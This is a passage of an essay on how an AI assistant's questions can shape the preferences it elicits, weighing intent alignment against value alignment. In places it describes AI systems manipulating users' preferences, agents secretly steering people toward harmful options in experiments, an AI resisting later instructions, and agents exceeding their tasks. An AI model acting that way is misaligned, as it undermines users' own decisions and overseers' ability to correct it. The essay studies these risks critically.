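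Small effects add up when one assistant serves many people, whereas a human secretary who phrased questions the same way could affect only a few employers. If the wording of a question changes only 3 answers in 100, a manager has almost no chance of noticing, but across a million bookings it moves 30,000 to the favoured venue. Even if each customer's answer were reasonable, the developer would still have decided where a great deal of money went.

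### Preferences that the AI can change

No developer has to plan any of this, because training can reward it by accident. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain how. AI researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores the AI's actions, and they assume it stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which works like this:

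current situation + current cognitive state + AI's action → next situation + next cognitive state

In their example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown them at −100. Once they have influenced him, he scores it at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the AI acts five times. Whether it should influence Bob depends on which version of him does the scoring:

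| Who scores the AI's actions | Total for influencing Bob | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + (4 × 100) = 300 | Influence him |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | Influence him |
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × −100 = −500 | Leave him alone |

Scoring by the original Bob's preferences, which looks safest here, would require the AI to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and find problems with all of them. Some reward undesirable influence. Others are so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. One of these allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction.

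They also point out that our verdict can change with the story even when the numbers stay the same. If the AI were encouraging Bob to take up exercise that he dislikes at first and later loves, many people would approve. The mathematics can't determine whether the earlier or the later Bob has authority.

This casts doubt on the idea that later endorsement gives an answer more authority. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training from human feedback resembles having the person score the AI at the end, because people judge responses after reading them. If developers trained the manager's assistant on how satisfied she was after the meeting, it could learn to ask questions that give her wants that are easy to satisfy, and she would sincerely endorse the result, as Bob would.

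Their definition of influence compares the person's cognitive state with what it would have been if the AI had done nothing, which makes it hard to apply to questions. Without the question, the manager might not have thought about the night, so any useful question would count as influence. An assistant that had to avoid all influence couldn't even remind her that the team needs somewhere to sleep.

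Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence preferences and try to limit how it does so. They treat elicitation as an intervention, and their model separates what the AI does from the "interaction structure", meaning how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. In the venue problem, the assistant could faithfully book the venue its principal chose, even though the wording of its question had steered that choice. This separation is harder to maintain with a language model, which produces the wording and the action in the same way.

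Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints:

- The AI shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- The AI shouldn't shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with a chosen baseline.
- It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their future options open.

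The limit on influence caps how much the manager's preferences can change, but in a close decision even a small change can alter the outcome. Suppose a neutral question would lead the manager to give travel a weight of 0.45, and the constraint allows a shift of 0.2 in either direction. The booking question moves the weight to 0.6 and the price question moves it to 0.3. Both are within the limit, so the assistant can still select the venue by choosing which question to ask. Even a limit of 0.02 would let it lower the weight to 0.43, which is enough to change the winner from A to B.

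Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch. They leave open how to measure preferences, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. They also have not tested whether an assistant could satisfy the constraints. Their suggestion that the requirements should grow with a system's influence is sensible, but it depends on how much influence AI systems have.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

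Experiments show that AI systems can change people's minds in conversation. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people took part in short online debates. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, the odds of the opponent moving towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater, with a wide uncertainty range of 26% to 161%. If 50 in 100 people would have moved towards a human debater's side, about 64 would have moved towards GPT-4's. Without the personal information, GPT-4 did not clearly outperform the humans.

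Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, also in 2025, and found that personalization mattered much less. Further training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Because this study was far larger, it is better evidence about what makes AI persuasive on political issues, though an assistant with years of someone's messages has much more information about them than either team's models had.

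An experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues is closer to the manager's situation because its 233 participants made decisions with an AI's help. Some of the AI agents had hidden instructions to steer participants towards a harmful option. In financial decisions, 62% of people with a manipulative agent shifted towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those with a neutral one. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The decisions were hypothetical, and the agents could make arguments as well as ask questions.

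These experiments used models that developers have since replaced with more capable ones, so they may understate what current assistants can do. They also provide little evidence about questions alone, because most of the models were used to persuade, and a person who notices an argument can argue back. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing the posts in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. The effect was tiny, but it required no argument. The experiments on wording, defaults and lists remain the best evidence about what an assistant could do just by asking.

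### Trivial, costly and irreversible decisions

For trivial decisions, the manager's answer is enough. If she takes the first of two identical rooms because the assistant mentioned it first, investigating whether she meant it would be absurd. The same is true when she has a slight preference and the decision can be changed with almost no effort. A hidden commission would still be objectionable, particularly to the hotel that lost the booking, but it wouldn't make the choice any less hers.

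When the decision is whether to book an expensive overnight stay for twelve people, the assistant should treat authority as a matter of degree. The principal's yes is a real decision, and the assistant shouldn't dismiss it just because she made it during the conversation. But it deserves less weight if the assistant hid the day venues or knew that she would have said no to a fair question about childcare. If she says yes to one fair question and no to another, and stands by neither answer, she still has a hard choice to make, and the assistant can't settle it by going with her latest answer.

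The case against relying on an answer is strongest when nobody can undo the result. Suppose an assistant asks the owner of a family firm, "Shall I accept the offer before they withdraw it?", and she says yes. If she would have said no to "Do you want to stop running the firm?", her yes isn't enough to justify a sale. But the assistant's belief that she would regret selling doesn't give it authority to refuse the offer either, since that prediction is even less her decision than her hurried yes. The assistant should give her more time to decide.

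Sometimes she can't have more time. If the offer really does expire at midnight, waiting is irreversible too. Her answer then has to count, even if the wording of the question influenced it, because nobody else has a better claim to decide whether she sells her firm.

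## How should an AI ask when the answer may not yet exist?

If a question helps form the answer, the assistant needs a way to ask it well. Decision researchers have worked on this problem, mainly for environmental damage and medical treatment. They compare the person asking to an architect who works with a client on a new house, rather than an archaeologist who digs up what is already there. Many different houses would suit the client, but a badly built one will fall down.

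Gregory and colleagues used this comparison to argue that people who design surveys about the value of nature should act as architects. They cite a 1979 experiment in which people said how many times worse for society a death from a given cause was than a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other, yet both groups gave almost the same multiples. For a death caused by alcohol, the first group's multiple was 0.91, or about $910,000, and the second group's was 0.89, or about $8,900. The two groups agreed closely on the relative seriousness of 34 causes of death, but apparently had no dollar figures in mind for an interviewer to uncover.

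### Four steps for building a value

Gregory and colleagues propose a procedure from decision analysis, which breaks a complicated choice into smaller judgements and combines them by an explicit rule. Their example is a pollutant dumped into Lake Michigan.

| Step | What the analyst does | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Structure the problem | Gets the facts from experts, and asks the people affected what matters to them | The survey's author decides what counts, and important concerns go missing |
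| Assess each part | Has people score each effect from 0 to 100, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach, and then weight the effects | People who judge everything at once attend to only a few features |
| Calculate the total | Combines the scores by a stated rule and converts the result to money | People have to invent a price for the whole lake |
| Vary the inputs | Recalculates with different scores and weights | A total that depends on one shaky answer passes for a firm one |

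The analyst also checks the answers against one another. If someone says that scenic beauty matters twice as much as jobs, and jobs four times as much as genetic diversity, they should agree that beauty matters eight times as much as genetic diversity. If they don't, they have to reconsider their answers.

The simplest way to combine scores is to add them, which works only if the value of one feature doesn't depend on another. The manager's promise of a free evening breaks this condition, because a free evening is worth nothing extra once everyone has gone home. Gregory and colleagues tell analysts to look for such cases, since they often reveal a concern that nobody has mentioned.

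This method takes time because the analyst works through the questions with three to ten groups of people. Gregory and colleagues also report the complaint that it needs as much art as science. A language model could take over much of the analyst's work, but not the principal's. Gregory and colleagues accept that their procedure, like every other, will affect the values it elicits. Its advantage is that it records what people were considering when they answered.

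Baron (1997) argues in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that people have ultimate standards but often lack the facts to apply them, so less has to be constructed. Someone may value the lives of wild animals without knowing what an oil spill does to sea otters, so she guesses. If Baron is right, an assistant can reduce the guesswork by supplying facts. It should look up each colleague's journey to the farmhouse instead of asking the manager whether the place is "convenient".

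### A building code

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposed a "building code", guidelines for avoiding faults in how people construct preferences. The idea suits cases where no answer exists yet, because a procedure can be faulty even if there was no true preference to find. Bond and colleagues quote one such fault, which is that people may solve the wrong problem, using options or objectives that they wouldn't think most important on reflection.

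Payne and colleagues add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. An assistant predicting which hotel the manager will click on late on a Friday should reproduce her haste, but one helping her reach a decision she can stand by should slow her down. An assistant trained to predict clicks may therefore be good at prediction when she needs help deciding.

*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an early attempt to put the code into practice. Two managers of oyster habitats tried a procedure in which people learn the judgement tasks and practise them on a familiar decision before turning to the real problem. Their weights seemed free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the most important feature extra weight when choosing, but a test on two people can show little more than that the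 procedure is workable.

### Does structured help work?

Much better evidence comes from trials of patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out a medical decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out what matters to them. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions and compared decision aids with usual care.

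| Outcome | Trials | People with a decision aid, compared with usual care | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 107 | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Passive role, with the clinician in control | 21 | 0.72 times as likely | High |
| Choice that matches their informed values | 21 | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
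| Regret about the decision | 22 | No clear difference | High |

The estimate implies that if 40 in 100 patients would make choices that match their informed values under usual care, 70 would do so with an aid. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* explains that confidence in this result is only moderate because so few of the trials reported it. Consultations took about a minute and a half longer when patients used the aid during the appointment, but took no extra time when they used it beforehand.

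Researchers usually ask patients about their values, then judge whether their choices match. A patient who works out her values with the aid and chooses accordingly counts as a success, even if she didn't hold those values a week earlier. The trials are therefore good evidence that structured help makes choices better informed and more coherent, but they can't show that it uncovers existing preferences. The regret result also provides no evidence that people are happier with their choices later.

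Some of the benefit probably comes from the information rather than from help with values. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) looked separately at exercises in which people work out what matters to them, for example by ranking side effects or dividing up a fixed number of points. These exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by 4 percentage points (uncertainty range 2 to 6), a modest gain of about one person in 25.

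The most effective exercises used multicriteria decision analysis, a method related to the lake procedure. Patients say how much each feature matters, and a model calculates which treatment fits their answers best. This is encouraging for Gregory and colleagues, but people who choose the best-fitting option may simply be deferring to the calculation. The manager might defer in the same way to an assistant that says "Your priorities point to the hotel."

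### Ends first, then contrasting examples

An assistant can structure the problem by asking what the meeting is for before showing any venues. Bond and colleagues quote a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin explained that hard choices are hard because the reasons on each side don't all come to mind at once. They also cite Leon (1999), in which people who started from their values developed a fuller picture of a decision than people who started from the alternatives.

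The assistant should keep asking follow-up questions until the principal names an end rather than a means. If the manager says "near the station", she has probably named a means. She may want to spare everyone a difficult journey, and a minibus to the farmhouse would do that just as well. Baron warns that people keep valuing the means even when an interviewer tells them that the end will be the same either way, so she may need prompting to tell the two apart. Showing her a short checklist of common concerns, such as step-free access, would then help, because people recognise many objectives that they fail to list.

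This adds an exchange before the manager sees anything she can book, and a broad question may get a vague reply. The checklist can also introduce concerns she didn't have. For a task like setting the tone of an invitation, she may only know what she wants when she sees it, so examples will usually be more useful than discussing her goals, as drafts were for DiscoverLLM's simulated users.

Examples teach more when they contrast. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 Dutch people to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. The participants had a history of other cancers. One group ranked six features of the treatments. Another compared 12 pairs of invented treatments. For example, one treatment might have severe side effects and a high certainty of success,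 and the other almost no side effects and a low certainty. Software used each person's earlier answers to choose pairs that they would find nearly equal. A control group made the choice without doing either exercise.

People who compared pairs felt no clearer about their values than the control group, but their choices matched those values more often. The second result is tentative because Yılmaz and colleagues hadn't planned this measure in advance. They also inferred people's values from the pairs in one group and from a ranking in the others, so the difference may come partly from how they measured values. The experiment is more useful as a warning that feeling clear about one's values and choosing consistently with them don't always go together, so an assistant shouldn't stop asking just because the manager says she now knows what she wants.

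A venue assistant could show her a basic venue that is easy to reach beside a remote, well-equipped one. Two or three such pairs would be bearable, but twelve would be tedious for anyone booking a meeting. The assistant would learn most about how she weighs travel against facilities from pairs she finds almost equally appealing, but a change of wording can also most easily change her choice between those.

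### Asking in two formats

The assistant can check whether an answer depends on how it asks by asking in more than one way. *Making Better Decisions* (Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, 2005) describes a study in which 63 men aged 55 to 75 rated states of health on a scale from death to perfect health, and also said how much life they would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. When researchers fed the answers into a model for choosing between surgery and watchful waiting for prostate cancer, the two methods led to different recommendations for 21% to 52% of the men, depending on how severe the cancer was. Only two of the 63 men ranked the states of health in the same order with both methods.

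With only one method, a clinic would have given every man a definite recommendation without knowing which recommendations depended on the method. Using both methods, it could identify the men who needed a longer conversation.

The same check works on the venues. The manager gives travel a weight of 0.6 when the assistant asks which venue she would rather book, and 0.3 when it asks what she would pay. Suppose a new venue, C, comes up that scores 8 for travel and 7 for facilities:

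| Venue | Travel | Facilities | Total when asked which to book | Total when asked what she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

C beats B by 7.6 to 5.6 in one format and by 7.3 to 6.8 in the other, and it beats A in both. The assistant sees only her answers, not the weights behind them, but she ranks C first whichever way it asks. The assistant can therefore recommend C with some confidence without settling how she ranks A and B.

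If C turns out to be full, the manager's choice between A and B depends on how the assistant asks. The assistant should treat the choice as open and ask her to decide, rather than average her two answers or go by the more recent one. It could say: "You picked A when I asked where you'd like to go, but you'd pay more for B. A is easier to reach and B has better rooms. Which matters more for this meeting?" Baron reports that decision analysts say they can usually remove inconsistencies by asking people to think about them. That gives the manager a considered decision, though it doesn't show that either of her earlier answers was the true one.

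Getting the same answer from two formats doesn't guarantee that a third would give it too. C's total is 7 + *w*, where *w* is the weight on travel, so C wins whenever *w* is between 0.2 and 0.75. If another fair question lowered the weight to 0.15, B would win by 7.4 to 7.15. The check also doubles the number of questions, so the assistant should save it for decisions where a wrong booking would be worse than taking up more of the manager's time.

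### Provisional answers and reversible bookings

An answer that the manager has just put together may not last, as the students' ratings of job features didn't, so the assistant should record the circumstances in which she gave it. A note such as "Chose A over B for the October meeting when asked which to book, with no prices shown" is better than "Prefers A" because the assistant can use it to see when the answer might no longer apply. The drawbacks are that the manager will sometimes have to confirm something she has already said, and that the assistant stores more about her.

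The assistant can also prefer steps that she can undo. Suppose a hotel charges £1,200 for a non-refundable booking and £1,320 for one she can cancel for free. She pays the £1,320 only if she keeps the booking, so the refundable option is cheaper on average if the chance that she cancels is more than 1 in 11. The extra £120 seems reasonable when she formed her preference only a minute ago.

But a provisional booking is also a default, and defaults influence what people decide. Johnson and colleagues describe a choice that New Jersey and Pennsylvania both gave drivers, between cheaper car insurance with a limited right to sue and more expensive insurance with a full right. The limited right was the default in New Jersey, where 79% of drivers had it, while the full right was the default in Pennsylvania, where 70% had it. An experiment that assigned the default found the same pattern, with 53%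 choosing the full right when it was the default and 23% when it wasn't.

So when the assistant holds a room at the hotel "just in case", it makes her more likely to choose the hotel. It could hold the farmhouse too, so that neither is the default, but then both venues have to turn other customers away while she decides.

### Which choices to leave unasked

An assistant that used all these methods on every detail would be useless. If two meeting rooms are identical, it should book one without asking. Johnson and colleagues recommend a well-chosen default when there is good evidence that one option suits most people, and help constructing a preference when there isn't. They also point out that every choice has some outcome if nobody acts, so an assistant that doesn't ask still affects the result.

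The danger is that the assistant decides what counts as trivial, and small amounts add up. Johnson and colleagues describe a habit with a 1% risk of death each year, which someone might accept until she learns that the risk over 30 years is more than 25%. Overspending by £3 a head on one lunch is hardly worth a question, but over 50 meetings of twelve people it comes to £1,800. The manager could catch this if the assistant gave her a short list of the choices it made without asking, though she would have one more thing to read.

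### What a rule about asking can take for granted

Anthropic's rules say that Claude should ask about genuine ambiguities and respect unstated background standards. Both rules suit a principal who already has an answer. In the first case, she meant one of the readings, and in the second, she would object at once if the assistant broke the standard.

The overnight stay fits neither rule, because the manager has settled nothing about it. If the assistant asks "Did you want the team to stay overnight?", the past tense may lead her to report a decision she never made. A better message would say that the question is open and let her leave it that way: "You haven't said whether the team will stay the night. Have you decided, or would you like to look at the options first?" Asking first whether she has decided would probably lead to fewer made-up answers, as a similar step did for the pollsters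 with their invented law. But a manager who could have decided in a few seconds will sometimes just answer "I don't know".

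## Is the problem worse for intentions than for values?

Evidence that people construct their answers weakens the case for intent alignment only if value alignment avoids the same difficulty. A developer who stopped asking the manager whether her team should stay overnight would still have to find out what is fair to the parents on the team. The obvious ways are to ask people or read what they have written, but those people may also have been making up their minds as they answered or wrote.

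Suppose the assistant asks its principal both "Do you want the team to stay overnight?" and "Would it be fair to make everyone stay?" If she hasn't thought about either question, she will improvise both answers.

### What intentions have in their favour

Moran's account implies that her answer to the question about staying can settle what she intends, but not whether staying is fair. If she says it is fair, she may be wrong, and a colleague with a baby can tell her so. People normally form intentions by making up their minds when the question comes up, but this is a poor way to find out what fairness requires. This advantage of intentions over values is conceptual, so no experiment on wording could remove it. But it concerns only her right to decide, and the assistant may still have steered the decision.

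Defenders of value alignment can reply that people's values are steadier than their intentions. The long-term studies do suggest that people's basic values last for years. But it is easy to compare a general value with a specific intention, which isn't a fair test:

| | Intention | Value |
|---|---|---|
| General | Hold a meeting to plan next year's work | Be fair to colleagues with children |
| Specific | Stay overnight at the hotel by the lake | Parents shouldn't have to miss the dinner where the best conversations happen |

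The manager is as firm about holding the meeting as she is about fairness, and she may not have settled the specific point in either case. Specific moral judgements also change with how the question is asked, as they did in the disease problem and the road safety programmes, both of which were about saving lives. An AI that acts on values needs specific judgements as much as one that follows instructions does.

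A narrow task also leaves less to construct. If the manager asks the assistant to book the larger of two rooms at a hotel she has chosen, she has hardly anything left to decide. An AI that aims at good values could treat even this booking as an open question, because the money might do more good elsewhere.

Intentions are also easier to correct as the work proceeds. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd lists four strengths of the approach. Developers are likely to try it if AGI arrives soon, and it lets them control the AGI they build, make some corrections if the first attempt goes wrong, and instruct the AGI to be honest and help with alignment. None of these requires the principal to have a complete intention at the start. By the time she says "stop", she has formed the intention to stop the AGI, whatever she did or didn't want earlier.

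But correction has its own difficulty. Herd worries that an AI trained to carry out its latest instruction might resist a new one. His best proposed fix is to make following the *next* instruction the AI's main goal and the current task secondary. The next instruction doesn't exist yet, so an AI with this goal could do well by leading its principal to give easy instructions. Herd sees this danger and suggests adding careful instructions against coercing the principal. But an assistant can influence an instruction without coercion, such as by choosing which question to ask.

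### Does following instructions perfectly require sharing the principal's values?

A commenter under Herd's essay argued that the approach doesn't avoid the problem of values, because people want an AI to do what they mean, and so the actual target is "Do what the Principal's values imply they mean". An AI that understood those values perfectly, and was properly motivated to act on them, would behave as if it held them itself. It would even stop when told to, because every instruction would implicitly include that requirement.

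Herd agreed that an AI would need a perfect understanding of the principal's values to get their meaning exactly right, but replied that following instructions is "much more fault-tolerant" than acting on values directly. The principal can specify as much as they want, and the AI can ask for clarification as often as it needs. If the assistant wrongly believes that the manager doesn't mind what the hotel costs, it will propose an expensive one and she will correct it, whereas an AI that acted on the same belief without checking would have spent the money.

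The critic's argument is about the principal's own values, which may be selfish or cruel. So even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that intent alignment turns into value alignment. Herd made a similar point in the thread. He accepted that there is a continuum between simple instruction-following and full alignment with a person's values, but added that it also matters which people the AI serves, and how many.

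The equivalence also fails when the principal's values don't settle a choice. The manager's values ruled out the remote lodge but allowed both the room in town and the hotel. An AI that knew those values perfectly still couldn't infer from them a decision she hadn't made. It would need a policy of either choosing for her or leaving the choice to her.

Another commenter doubted that there is a single correct reading of someone's values. If a smoker keeps failing to quit, the mistake could be either the smoking or the attempts to quit, depending on whether they really want to smoke. No policy can satisfy both readings. The critic wondered whether the remaining difference was how much initiative an AI takes. An AI with maximum initiative, asked to fetch coffee, might reorganize its principal's life so that they slept better and no longer wanted coffee.

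The critic has a stronger case about the gaps that an AI fills without asking. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* gives the example of someone who wants a document summarized but nothing important left out. The AI has to predict how that person would resolve the conflict, or recognize that it can't and ask. It must also distinguish what they want in the moment from what they would endorse on reflection, and according to the essay, there is no sharp line between an AI that does this and one that doesn't. An assistant that follows instructions therefore has to draw on its principal's values all the time, even if it never adopts them as its goal.

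Herd's reply covers cases where the assistant misreads something the manager has already decided. It is weaker where the assistant's question shaped her answer, because she may not object until she sees the result. An AI that acts on widely shared values lacks even this check unless somebody has the right to overrule it.

### From one booking to a project of many hours

Suppose the manager now gives the assistant a larger job, to redesign how the company trains new staff. Imagine that every hour of work raises two choices her instruction leaves open, and that the assistant picks something she would accept 95% of the time. The chance that she would accept every choice is then:

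| Length of the work | Open choices | Chance that she would accept them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 0.95² = 90% |
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.95¹⁶ = 44% |
| 20 hours | 40 | 0.95⁴⁰ = 13% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the choices as independent. In a real project, an early choice may make many later ones easier or spoil them. But the calculation shows why a method that works for a booking can fail for a long project, even if the assistant guesses equally well in both. To avoid guessing, the assistant would have to ask the manager forty questions.

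Nobody could have asked her most of those questions at the start. The question of whether trainees should work in pairs comes up only after she has decided to train them in groups, and she may have chosen groups because the assistant happened to mention them first. She could then give a series of consistent answers that all depend on that accident, like the students who priced other goods in line with an arbitrary first figure.

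A long project also gives her more chances to change course, and she will know much more about training after ten hours of it than she did at the start. If the assistant consults her before each major step, it will catch some errors early, but its wording may influence her each time.

AI agents already take on work of this length, with mixed results. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision because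 work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

A failure in these figures could mean that the agent lacked the skill, misread what the researcher wanted, or had to make a choice the researcher hadn't considered, and the percentages don't separate these causes. Benchmarks tend to rule out the third. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a widely cited measurement by an organisation that tests AI systems, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so the people who wrote them had already decided what a good result would be. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length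 of tasks agents can manage in real research.

Greater ability doesn't guarantee a better grasp of intent either. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that this recent OpenAI model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted, and often goes beyond the task. This is one commentator's judgement, and it mostly concerns what users already wanted.

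Long delegations seem to weaken the advantage of intentions over values because asking about everything becomes impractical. The assistant has to fill more gaps from what it knows of the manager's values, so it behaves more like an AI aligned with those values. An AI with good values of its own could do the whole project without asking her anything, but it would make decisions that the manager was entitled to make.

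The issue matters for Herd's wider strategy. He thinks the best hope is to use intent alignment as a stepping stone, with people instructing an AGI to help them solve value alignment. The AGI would only have to understand instructions well enough for that one job. But the job would be long and exceptionally open-ended, and people would be asking for help partly because they didn't know what a solution looked like. Herd calls launching an AGI on an imperfect scheme "quite a gamble".

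### When the principal is an organisation

If the assistant works for the company instead of the manager, there may be no single mind that could hold the intention. Suppose three directors have to approve the overnight stay, and they agree that it should go ahead only if it would help the team and the company can afford it. Each has a settled opinion:

| | Would it help the team? | Can we afford it? | Should the team stay? |
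|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the assistant asks the directors to vote on the two reasons, both pass and it books the hotel, but if it asks them to vote on the stay itself, they reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. None of the directors improvised an answer or changed their mind, but the company had no intention about the stay until somebody chose a procedure. An assistant that drafts the agenda can therefore choose the result without influencing anyone's opinion.

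An organisation's intentions are also easier to check than an individual's. A company's rules can specify in advance which vote counts, and its minutes record what the directors decided, so the assistant can look up whether the company has formed an intention, which it can't do with the manager. Humanity has no such rules or minutes, so an AI that needs to know people's shared values has to combine their answers by a method they never agreed on. It could partly avoid this problem by acting only on values that nearly everyone holds, such as not wanting people to starve, but those values don't determine where a company holds its meetings.

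Official procedures cover only some of what an AI needs to know. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* asks what an AI should do if a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel through which a company gives it instructions. If it ignores the programmer, it must have some other method of working out what the company intends, and its developers will find that method harder to inspect. If it obeys, it either can't recognize the takeover or doesn't care what the company really intends. A formal vote partly solves this, because the AI can check whether the directors approved the instruction without guessing at their wishes. But no vote covers the hundreds of small choices in a long project, and the essay points out that a company may not know who is in charge. Herd also has no good solution for how an AI should resolve conflicting instructions from a group, though he isn't sure how serious that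 problem is.

The manager can end a conflict between her own wants by making up her mind, but the second director can't end the board's disagreement that way. One could reply that groups add nothing new because an AI can weigh several people's wants in the same way as one person's conflicting wants, but this underestimates the difference.

### What researchers would have to measure

The manager can settle her own intention but not what is fair, her values can leave a choice open, and a board's decision can depend on how it votes. These points are conceptual, so they hold whatever psychologists find. Whether specific intentions shift more than specific moral judgements is an empirical question. The existing studies can't be compared directly, because the long-term research on values repeats the same questions, while the experiments on framing change them. Researchers would need to ask the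 same people about both their intentions and their moral judgements, with matching changes of wording, and repeat the questions months later.

There is also no evidence yet on the effect of a project's length. Before a long project, researchers could ask principals to write down everything they had already decided, then record each further choice and whether the principal later reversed it. Writing the list might lead people to make decisions they would otherwise have left open, so a second group would need to start without one. If the two groups ended up with very different projects, writing the list would have changed the decisions it was meant to record.
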